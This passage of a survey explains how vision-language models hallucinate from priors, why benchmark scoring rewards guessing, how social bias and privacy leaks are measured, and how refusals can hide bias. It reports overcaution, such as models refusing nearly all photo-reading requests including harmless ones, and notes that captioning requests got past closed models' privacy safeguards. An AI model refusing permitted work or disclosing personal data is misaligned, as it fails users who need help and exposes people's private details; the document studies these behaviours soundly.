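The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors. Each question had four options, so guessing among the three wrong ones would have produced the usual count in about a third of errors.

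When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, models still gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when they added parts. Reporting four legs on a three-legged dog is a clear case of hallucination. An added leg may be easier to detect because it is visible in the image.

The picture, rather than the question, seems to trigger the prior. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Warning the models that some images had been altered and telling them to count only what is visible also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. If the models were counting badly only because nothing prompted them to look closely, the warning should have helped far more.

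Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with the models' reasoning switched off. When they switched it on in four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points. They didn't try this with GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, which may do much better when they reason first. In the 2025 test, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell as they reasoned for longer still.

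*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) extends this kind of test beyond counting, with two older models. On questions about whether something is in the picture, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.1% on the original images to 57.7% on the altered ones, and 36.5% of its answers followed the prior. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 62.3%. But on industrial images, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), which suggests that a prior is not the main obstacle everywhere.

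These pictures are all rare by design. A model that outputs "four" for every dog will almost never be wrong on ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to teach it to count legs.

### Lost in the encoder, or later?

A better vision encoder would help if the current one fails to register the extra leg, but it won't help much if the leg is in the features and has no effect on the answer. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features, and it could tell the number of legs with 95% accuracy on a task where the complete models scored 2%.

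In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into an estimate. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. They called an error a "visual-utilization failure" if the model's internal numbers contained enough evidence for the right answer, and a "visual-representation failure" if they did not.

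To look for the evidence, they took the image tokens at each layer of the language backbone and applied the step that normally turns the model's final numbers into a ranking of possible next words. If the photograph shows a red traffic light, "red" should rank above "green" and the other colours in the tokens that cover the light. A small classifier, or probe, uses the rankings from all the layers to classify whether the colour is there. A second probe is used to check that the model has located the object. The image comes before the question in both models, and tokens can draw only on what precedes them, so the question can't have influenced the evidence.

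The probes found the right evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each photograph, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and ran the probes again. If μ is the true share of errors in which the model had the evidence, then

μ ≥ 1 − P(nothing found in the original) / P(nothing found with noise)

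For LLaVA, the probes found nothing in 15.6% of the errors on the original photographs. The published bound of 77.5% implies that they found nothing in about 69% once the noise was added (1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.775). For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%. The encoder would then be responsible for at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39% of Qwen's, and even these shares include any information lost in the projection layer or when the backbone processes the image tokens.

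The bound assumes that when evidence is missing, the probe finds none at least as often as it does on the noisy images. Nobody can check this directly. The assumption could fail if the probe partly detects what an object usually looks like. The tokens for a banana might rank "yellow" highly because the backbone has recognised a banana, even if the encoder recorded little about its colour. The noise test wouldn't reveal this, because noise hides the banana as well as its colour. Finding evidence for "red" also doesn't show that there was less evidence for "green".

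An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some independent support. They made the models attend more strongly to the part of the image that contained the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference is in the expected direction, but three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so stronger attention to the right region is often not enough to correct the answer. The intervention also made nearly 5% of the correct answers wrong. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise report that when models gave the usual number, they attended less to the parts they were supposed to count, and that strengthening this attention reduced the errors.

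These estimates come from two 7-billion-parameter models that are no longer current, and from questions about objects that were in the picture. A probe can look for a traffic light's colour in the patches that show the light, but it has no such patches to examine for a mug that was never on the desk. For invented objects, the comparable test is whether the image tokens indicate that a mug is unlikely anywhere in the picture. Veikherman and colleagues mention questions about whether an object is present only as an extension of their method.

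### Why inventions come late in a description

In a long description, each word depends on the words already written as well as on the image. In 2023, Zhou, Cui and colleagues built LURE, a method for correcting descriptions, and found that invented objects tended to be ones that often appear alongside other objects in the description, that the model gave a low probability when it wrote them, and that come late in the text. The first feature fits a prior, the second fits weak evidence, and the third looks like drift, in which a model that has written "laptop" and "desk" adds a mug because of those words.

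Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, had six open models describe 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO and compared the objects in the descriptions with the dataset's annotations. They then tested seven methods that detect hallucinations from the probabilities of the model's words or from numbers inside the model, such as how strongly it attends to the image when it produces a word. As a baseline, they predicted hallucinations using only how far into the description a word appeared.

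The baseline uses neither the photograph nor the identity of the word it scores. Its average AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the best of the seven methods and 0.50 for guessing. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a word's position relative to the length of the description outperformed all seven methods.

Later parts of a description might contain more hallucinations because they cover harder objects, rather than because of drift. People and models both tend to describe large, obvious things first and leave small things, which are harder to recognise, until last. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues asked the models to start with the smallest and least obvious parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its descriptions, and position became a poor predictor of hallucination. If text length were the main cause, the errors should have stayed near the end. Much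 of the position effect in LLaVA is therefore probably due to how hard the objects are to recognise, though the size of the change varied between models.

The text a model has already written contributes to some of the objects it invents. Chen and colleagues cut each description off just before the invented object, replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, and checked whether the model still predicted the same object. If it did, the preceding words alone were enough to produce the object; otherwise, something in the photograph had contributed.

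Most methods that read the model's internal numbers beat those based on word probabilities only for the first kind of invention. Two that measure attention performed almost as well in LLaVA-1.5-13B when the photograph was grey, so they can't have been checking the words against the image. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it nearer the start, both methods' scores fell. Replacing those sentences with uninformative text hardly changed the scores, so position accounted for over 90% of the fall. An internal signal that predicts hallucination well may therefore have little to do with its cause. Tests that change the signal, like the attention experiment by Veikherman and colleagues, give stronger evidence of a cause.

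### Why the model answers at all

Weak evidence and a strong prior explain which wrong answer a model gives, but not why it answers instead of expressing uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces errors for statistical reasons and that later scoring teaches models to guess rather than abstain.

The first part of the argument compares writing with sorting. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them plausible errors, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

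err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| / |E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so |V| / |E| is close to zero. If the training data contain no clue to the date, the model can sort no better than chance, so err_sort is about one half and nearly everything the model writes about that birthday will be wrong unless it abstains.

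The result holds even if every statement in the training data is true. It also implies, roughly, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, because a system that answered only from a database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be a poor model of language.

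The second part of the argument is that later training could teach a model to abstain in such cases but often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better policy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

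Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 30% sure of its answer would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points by guessing, so it should abstain. This is an argument about incentives, and they didn't train models under the two scoring rules to measure the difference.

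In the example of the woman at her desk, the argument about rare facts fits the date when the hospital opened, which may appear only once in the training data. It doesn't fit the mug, because the photograph shows that there is none. The general bound still applies, since a prompt can include an image, but it only changes the question to how badly the model sorts true descriptions of this image from false ones. The closest case that Kalai and colleagues discuss is counting the letters in a word. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly failed at this, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, did it reliably. They attribute such errors to a poor model rather than to missing facts. On CounterCount, reasoning brought a much smaller improvement, so the difficulty with images isn't just a lack of step-by-step reasoning.

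The theory also doesn't predict the direction of visual errors. Its sorting problem draws the wrong statements at random, while most of the wrong answers on CounterCount were one particular number. Scoring can explain why a model that is uncertain how many legs a dog has gives a number at all, but it is the prior that explains why the number is four. A tester could check the effect of scoring by asking about the same images with and without a stated penalty for mistakes. This wouldn't work with DO-Bench or the multiple-choice version of CounterCount as they stand, because neither allows "not sure" as an answer.

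## Does social bias run in consistent directions?

A model that reports four legs on a three-legged dog is relying on its prior, and its training may have given it priors about people as well. Suppose a user asks for five words to describe a heavily built man at a desk, and the model includes "lazy". The word is offensive and nothing in the photograph supports it, but one such answer doesn't establish social bias, because the model might call one person in fifty lazy whatever they look like, or it might be responding to the mess on the desk. To find out, a tester has to compare the model's descriptions of a heavily built man and a thin man at the same desk, and repeat the comparison with many desks.

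### A worked comparison

Suppose a tester takes 200 photographs of people at desks and makes two versions of each, one showing a woman and the other a man, with everything else unchanged. The model sees one version at a time and recommends a salary for the same job. For each pair, let d be the man's figure minus the woman's. If d averages $1,500 with a standard deviation of $9,000, the standard error of the average is

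9,000 / √200 ≈ $636

The average difference is about 2.4 standard errors above zero. A model that favoured neither sex would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about $250 to $2,750, so the model probably favours men, but the amount could be trivial or substantial.

A score that ignored the sign of d would not show this. If the differences in the example follow a normal distribution, the two salaries in a pair differ by about $7,300 on average. They would differ by about $7,200 for a model whose answers were equally variable but favoured neither sex.

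An average can also hide biases that cancel out. If the model recommends more for men than women as mechanics, but more for women than men as nurses, d may average zero, so the tester should look at each occupation separately. And if the 200 pairs come from only 20 original photographs, they carry less information than 200 unrelated pairs, and the test has to account for this.

### Generated people and 57 million answers

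Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, using about 171,000 synthetic pictures of people at work, grouped into nearly 14,000 sets. The pictures in a set show the same scene and differ only in the person's apparent race, sex or physical type (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed).

Five open models answered five main prompts about every picture. They had to describe the image, give a backstory, pretend to be the person and, in two of the prompts, list five keywords about the person's characteristics or personality. None of the prompts mentioned race, sex or body type. With three random seeds per picture and some further prompts, the models produced more than 57 million answers. GPT-4o answered each of the same five prompts about 78,000 times, using a smaller sample.

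An automatic tool, the Perspective API, scored the toxicity of each answer from 0 to 1. For each set of pictures, Howard and colleagues then calculated

MaxToxicity = highest toxicity in the set − lowest toxicity in the set

| Average MaxToxicity, "characteristics" prompt | Race and sex vary (12 pictures) | Physical type and sex vary (10) | Physical type and race vary (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
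| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

MaxToxicity doesn't measure direction, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge. It would be above zero even if toxicity varied at random, and it would tend to be higher in larger sets. For normally distributed scores, the expected gap between highest and lowest is about 3.1 standard deviations in a set of 10 and 4.1 in a set of 30. Set size may therefore explain much of the rise in the last column, but it can't explain why the middle column is higher than the first, because the middle column's sets are slightly smaller.

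Social bias runs in a consistent direction in the sets with the largest gaps, those above the 90th percentile. Where race and sex varied, pictures of Black men and women produced the most toxic answer in 40% to 50% of these sets for all five open models. These are two of the twelve groups, so chance would give about 17%. Where physical type and sex varied, pictures of obese people produced the most toxic answer 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

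Some of this may come from the scoring tool, which could rate a plain mention of someone's weight as toxic. But other measures show the same pattern for body type. Models used the fewest words associated with competence when describing obese and old people. They also rated obese people lower on job performance, competence and warmth, using numerical scales that don't depend on the toxicity tool.

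Apart from body type, those ratings mostly showed no meaningful differences between groups. Models that gave their most toxic descriptions disproportionately to Black people still gave them about the same numerical ratings as others. Stereotypes can appear more easily in a list of keywords. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B used "rapper" and "impoverished" disproportionately often for Black men. BakLLaVA used "studious" and "reserved" for young Asian people, and flattering stereotypes like these would hardly affect a toxicity score.

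### Do the pictures differ in more than group?

Howard and colleagues discuss Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection that nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of their life constant, because race has shaped that life. They reply that they changed a picture, not a person. This answers the philosophical objection well, but there is also a practical one. An image generator trained on stereotyped pictures might give a Black woman a cheaper jacket or a sterner expression than a White man in the same scene, and the model being tested might respond to those differences rather than to race or gender.

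As a check, Howard and colleagues ran the prompts on 4,934 real photographs from another collection. All the models again produced their most toxic answers for pictures of Black people, so the generated faces can't be the only cause. But real photographs of different people also differ in clothes, background and other details, which could affect the answers.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. The researchers started with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations, and used an image editor from Google's Gemini family to change only the face. Each photograph has ten versions, one for each combination of five racial categories and two sexes, making 480 images in total.

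The edits mostly stayed within the face, where the images changed about six times as much as elsewhere. Expressions still changed in 12% of the images. When Chen and colleagues removed those images from a test of which person looked safer to approach, the order of the groups' win rates barely changed (rank correlation 0.94).

They also repeated part of the experiment with a second image editor, made by OpenAI, and the results were less reassuring. For three models and two questions, they counted how often the bias had the same direction with both editors. In five of the twelve comparisons of race or sex, the direction agreed only half the time, as it would by chance, and in four it always agreed. Disagreement isn't surprising with just two photographs per occupation in each comparison, but it means the direction found for a single occupation could depend on the editor.

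The background of a photograph also affects how much bias is measured. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro guess people's salaries and education from their edited images and from VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs in which scenes vary. For salary, the distribution of guesses for Black people was about five times as far from the overall distribution in VisBias as in the edited images. For education, it was about twice as far in the edited images as in VisBias. Uncontrolled photographs can therefore make a bias look either larger or smaller than it is.

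### What a forced choice measures

In one task, Chen and colleagues showed the model two versions of the same photograph and asked it to choose which person appeared more likely to have a higher income. Two similar questions were about education and about whom the model "would feel more comfortable approaching" to ask for directions. They showed each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a result only if the model chose the same person both times.

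The table lists the share of pairings between groups (such as Black women and White men) in which one group won more than 90% of the time:

| One-sided pairings | Income | Education | Comfortable to approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The models' biases were highly systematic in direction. Their choices favoured men on income, with White men often near the top and Black women near the bottom, and favoured women on approachability. Win rates were also correlated between models, at 0.71 to 0.91 for income and 0.49 to 0.71 for approachability across the 45 pairs.

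But when a model must choose one person, even a tiny difference in its estimates can produce a win rate of 100%. If it estimates that the man earns $50,100 and the woman $50,000, it should choose the man every time, and the win rate would not show that the gap was only $100. Requiring the model to choose the same person in both orders could also exaggerate the pattern by removing cases where it favored neither person. This had little effect in practice. Chen and colleagues discarded 19% of all comparisons, but inconsistent choices accounted for only about 2 percentage points of that, and refusals for most of the rest.

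A bigger problem is that the prompt instructed the model to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. A model that chose White men for income may have correctly described how people would judge. The result shows that the models have learned the same stereotypes, but not that they would apply them when helping a user.

In their other tasks, Chen and colleagues didn't ask the models about society's views. When the models saw one image at a time and chose a salary band for the person, all four chose higher bands for men on average. On education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women, while Qwen favoured men. Most of these differences are uncertain because they rest on only 48 original photographs. Across the eight combinations of model and question, the 95% interval for the difference between men and women excluded zero in one,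 and the interval for race excluded zero in four.

Another measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares whole distributions of answers and had intervals above zero in all eight cases. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure can't be negative and random variation alone pushes it above zero, as it does with MaxToxicity.

In the last task, the one closest to a real decision, the model played a hiring manager and recommended a salary based on a photograph and a short biography. Each face appeared with the same 50 biographies for each occupation, which gave 24,000 recommendations per model.

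Llama's recommendations varied significantly with race in all six occupations. Chen and colleagues ran 18 tests on GPT-5, covering race, sex and their interaction in each occupation. Only one gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro had six such results out of 18, more than expected by chance, but no significant effect across all occupations combined. Effects in opposite directions in different occupations may have cancelled out.

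GPT-5 therefore made strongly one-sided choices when asked to imitate society's judgements, but showed no clear bias when it was given a biography and asked to make a decision. This doesn't prove that it is fair, because the p-value for race across all occupations was 0.055 and a few very large salaries can make real differences hard to detect. The tasks also differ in several ways, so it is unclear whether the biography, the role of hiring manager or the absence of a second face caused the different results. One could find out by asking the income question without the sentences about stereotypes.

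### MultiTrust's fairness tasks

The form of the question also changes the result in MultiTrust, the benchmark of 21 models from 2024 and earlier. In one task, the models declined an average of 93.79% of user requests that assumed a stereotype and came with relevant pictures. In another, Zhang and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. The models differed much more on this task, and proprietary models did better than open ones.

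Models agreed most with stereotypes about age, and much less with those about sex, race or religion. Developers may have focused safety training on the other topics. Age bias is also harder to judge, because age sometimes justifies a different answer, such as a simpler explanation for a child. When asked to choose between options shown as pictures, several recent models refused ideological questions more readily than questions about culture or lifestyle. A high refusal rate on one topic therefore does not reliably predict how a model will respond to another.

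MultiTrust also tests for unequal treatment. The models judged from photographs whether people were competent for a job, and Zhang and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the judgements were related to attributes such as sex or age. The test compares the observed counts O with the counts E that one would expect if the attribute made no difference:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a model judges 300 men and 300 women, and calls 180 of the men and 150 of the women competent. Overall it calls 55% competent, so the expected counts are 165 competent and 135 not competent in each group. Every observed count is 15 away from its expected value, so

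χ² = 2 × 15²/165 + 2 × 15²/135 ≈ 6.06

A value this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time, which is the p-value. MultiTrust treats a high p-value as a sign of fairness. The trouble is that the p-value depends on the number of photographs as well as on the bias:

| Photographs | Men called competent | Women called competent | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
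| 600 | 180 of 300 | 150 of 300 | 6.06 | 0.014 |
| 6,000 | 1,800 of 3,000 | 1,500 of 3,000 | 60.6 | below 0.001 |

The model is equally biased in all three rows, with a gap of ten percentage points, but it would look fair with 60 photographs. With 20,000 photographs of each sex, even a one-point gap would usually be close to significant. If a model declines half of the 626 items in MultiTrust's task, there are fewer judgements to test, which tends to raise its p-value.

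Even when the number of photographs is fixed, a higher p-value doesn't mean a fairer model. If a model has no bias at all, its p-value is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is no better a sign of fairness than 0.3. MultiTrust's combined score partly avoids this problem by counting only how many attributes have a statistically significant link to the judgements, but significance still depends on sample size.

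The test doesn't show the direction either, since χ² would be the same if the model had favoured women by the same amount. Reporting the gap with its uncertainty would be more informative. In the example with 600 photographs, the gap is ten points in favour of men, with a 95% interval from about two to 18. The gap might still not be due to sex, because photographs of different people can also differ in dress and setting.

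### Does refusing remove the bias?

Testers have no judgements to compare when a model declines to judge people by their photographs. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, sampled 300 prompts from each of four existing bias benchmarks. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to between 49% and 97% of them, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 81% and 100%. Some open models had similar rates. Where few answers remain, they may come from an unusual selection of prompts.

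A model can also treat groups differently in how often it refuses to answer. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o declined to list characteristics for 4% to 6% of the pictures of obese people, about five times as often as for other groups. If the withheld answers would have been the most toxic ones, the refusals lowered GPT-4o's toxicity score while making it less useful for pictures of obese people.

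To test whether refusals might be hiding bias, Hirota and colleagues gave models tasks unrelated to the person in the picture. They attached a photo of a face with a note such as "I've attached my photo" and asked the model to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a term such as linear algebra, or answer exam questions. They checked a sample of requests to five of the 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found no refusals. The faces came from FairFace, a collection of close-up photographs labelled by sex and seven racial categories, and the researchers balanced the other characteristics between groups.

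For the stories, they compared the characters' jobs, personalities and other attributes between groups of users. For the explanations, another language model judged which version was more technical, without any information about the user. For the exam questions, they compared accuracy. Each score runs from 0 for no difference to 100 for the largest possible one:

| | Stories: sex | Stories: race | Explanations: sex | Explanations: race | Exam: sex | Exam: race |
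|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that all 20 models are biased, but scores above zero aren't enough to show this. These scores also ignore direction, so chance differences in either direction raise them. For example, if a job appears in only four stories, an unbiased model will split it evenly between male and female users only 37.5% of the time. Shuffling the user labels and recalculating would show how much of each score is noise, which probably matters most for the low scores on exam questions.

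The direction of the bias is better evidence that it is systematic, because random variation would not be expected to follow familiar stereotypes. GPT-4o's stories disproportionately featured mechanics and software developers for male users and nurses for female users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give White users more difficult explanations of physics terms than it gave other users.

The stories don't show whether a model is stereotyping the user or the character. A model may write about a woman because the user appears to be a woman, which Hirota and colleagues accept as personalisation, and then make the character a nurse because nurses in its training text are usually women. That would still be a stereotype, but about the character. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking for a story about a man, whoever the user is.

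Refusal can hide bias without removing it. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge people directly, but they still wrote different stories for different users. The four proprietary models tested did show less bias in the stories than the 16 open models, averaging 19 over sex and race compared with 29.

Models that scored low on one task didn't tend to score low on others, with correlations between tasks ranging from −0.11 to 0.21. Within a task, models with large differences by sex also tended to have large differences by race, with correlations from 0.49 for stories to 0.93 for exam questions. The correlation for exam questions may partly reflect ability, because weaker models guess more often, and guessing makes accuracy vary more between any two groups.

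The newest commercial models in these studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025, so the results don't show whether models released in 2026 have the same biases.

### How far does the direction come from the data?

Some of the bias probably enters through the language backbone. Howard and colleagues gave the backbones of their five open models a written description of each person instead of a picture. The backbones' MaxToxicity scores correlated with those of the complete models at 0.50 to 0.77. Most of the complete models scored somewhat higher, so the pictures or the training on images may have added to the problem.

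Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined image training data directly in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. Software found nearly 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, and labelled their apparent sex and race. It labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people were about four times as common as Black people, the next largest group.

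Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Among the matching images, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, about three times its usual level. The share of White people was 22% lower. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim or a police officer, but a model trained to match captions with images could still learn the association.

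The racial labels are fairly uncertain. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64 between the software and human annotators and 0.65 between two human annotators.

To test whether training data predict a model's bias, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they calculated the share of women in images whose captions contained it. They also measured whether CLIP models trained on the same data placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men. In one CLIP model, a linear fit on the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in bias between words, depending on which photographs they used for the test. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on related data, the figure was about 64%. The results for race were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who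 weren't White.

This is strong evidence that gender bias in these models follows the direction of the data, but the study doesn't show that the gender counts cause the bias. Captions containing "nurse" also differ from other captions in the rest of their wording, and the pictures contain uniforms and hospital beds. Even if a developer balanced the number of men and women in the "nurse" examples, those associations might preserve some of the bias. Training the same model on the original data and on a rebalanced version would test this. The evidence linking LAION to chat models is also incomplete, because many vision-language models use encoders trained on other datasets.

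Comparing models with the same design but different training data comes closer to an experiment. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on a collection of about two billion images. With the larger collection, the average probability of the label "criminal" for photographs of Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. This suggests that more web data made the bias worse.

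Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, found that the effect of a larger training set depends on the size of the model. They tested 14 versions of CLIP on 597 standardised photographs of people in identical grey T-shirts. When the training set grew to two billion images, larger models applied the label "criminal" 65% more to Black men and 69% more to Latino men, while smaller models applied it 20% and 47% less. (The figures for the smaller models match differences in percentage points, so the others probably are too.) The data clearly made a difference, but the two training sets differ in content as well as size, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the change.

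More training data may also make a model's biases more like people's. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that the larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely its first impressions of faces resemble people's in structure.

The "criminal" rates need careful interpretation because Birhane and colleagues' test is another forced choice. CLIP had to pick one of eight labels, of which only "human being" was inoffensive. One of the smaller models, trained on LAION-400M, labeled 89% of Black men "criminal", but also 63% of White men. With two billion training images, the rates fell to 49% and 27%, yet the gap between the groups only shrank from 26 percentage points to 23.

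## When do models give away personal data?

Privacy leaks are harder to test for than social bias. A tester can check for bias by changing the person in a photograph and keeping the question the same, but a model that reads the same address from the same letter can help one person and expose another. A model can read personal data in an image, repeat it from the conversation, infer it from clues, or reproduce it from training data.

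### Judging a disclosure by its setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it takes place in. To describe a flow, one has to specify five things. The table does this for two uses of the photographed letter from the cardiology clinic:

| | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
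| Type of data | Photograph of the letter | Photograph of the letter |
| Whom it concerns | The woman at the desk | The woman at the desk |
| Sender | Her AI assistant | Her AI assistant |
| Recipient | Her family doctor | A company she has applied to |
| Condition on the transfer | She agreed to it for her treatment | She doesn't know about it |

A filter that looks for addresses or medical terms would treat the two columns alike, so it would either block the message to the doctor or allow the one to the company.

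Models have some knowledge of these norms. In MultiTrust, Zhang and colleagues asked 21 models from 2024 and earlier to rate how acceptable people would find 98 uses of personal data, such as a clothing shop recording purchases to make recommendations. GPT-4 Vision's ratings correlated with people's at 0.74, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's at 0.48. When an irrelevant picture was attached to the same text, GPT-4 Vision's correlation was 0.73 but LLaVA's fell to zero, so LLaVA's knowledge of privacy norms was evidently fragile.

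### Reading data in the picture

To protect private details in a photograph, a model must first recognise that they are private. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could do this on 500 Flickr photographs from the VISPR collection, half of which showed private details such as a home address, a credit card or a licence plate. The models were right 72.30% of the time on average. On 800 pictures from a second collection, VizWiz-Priv, the average was 58.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. The private details in those pictures are blurred, so a model has to infer from the surroundings what they were.

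A harder task was to decide whether the answer to a particular question would involve the private content. For example, the answer to a question about the addressee on a photographed envelope would involve it, while the answer to one about the stamps would not. Average accuracy was 55.33%, and guessing would again give 50%. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered "yes" to nearly every question, and InternLM-XC answered "no" to nearly every one. Only GPT-4 Vision (79%) and Gemini 1.0 Pro (73.5%) scored above 70%. ShareGPT4V, which had been the best of the 21 models at spotting private photographs (81.8%), scored 49.5% here.

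A model that can't tell which questions are sensitive can protect personal data only by refusing harmless questions too. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to read personal details from 195 pictures that other people had posted, Claude 3 Sonnet refused 97.95% of the requests, even when the prompt did not mention privacy. GPT-4 Vision came second, but in one published example, it read out the home address on a decorated cake even though the prompt included an instruction to protect private information.

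Refusing nearly every request works well in that test because every request is about someone else's data. It would work poorly for people who need help reading their own. Blind people took the pictures in VizWiz-Priv, which include pill bottles and pregnancy tests, and many of them presumably wanted to know what the label or the test showed.

The form of the request also affects disclosure. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, introduce MM-Privacy, a dataset of forms and tables filled with invented personal details. They tested disclosure by asking for those details in several ways, after instructing the model to decline if it saw a privacy problem. The study is recent but the models in its main comparison date from 2023 and 2024. For email addresses, the results were:

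| | Disclosed on direct request | Disclosed in a caption | Disclosed in a classification task | Refused direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 84% | 70% | 18% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 50% | 10% | 2% | 46% |
| PaliGemma | 31% | 29% | 32% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% | 13% | 0% | 99% |

The type of request that draws out the most personal data varies by model. Idefics2 and LLaVA-1.6 disclosed most when asked directly, but LLaVA-1.5 disclosed addresses only in captions, so a developer who tested only direct questions would have missed those leaks. Chen and colleagues report that indirect tasks such as captioning also got past the safeguards of closed models more often than direct requests did.

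PaliGemma never refused a direct request, but it disclosed the address less than a third of the time. It probably failed to read many of the forms or to follow the request, so its low disclosure rate isn't evidence that it protects personal data.

Some of these disclosures may not be leaks. In three of MM-Privacy's four scenarios, the user is an employer or a bank employee who needs help with a form that an applicant has filled in. Under contextual integrity, reading the form to that user could be appropriate. The test counts it as a failure because it classifies data only by type, regardless of who receives it.

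### When a model acts on what it reads

An agent, a model that can use tools such as email, may disclose data without showing it to the user. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April 2026 with four commercial models: Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The models saw 50 synthetic screenshots and documents containing personal data such as phone numbers, passwords and card numbers. In one task they could save useful details as a note, and in another they could email the details to a fixed operations inbox.

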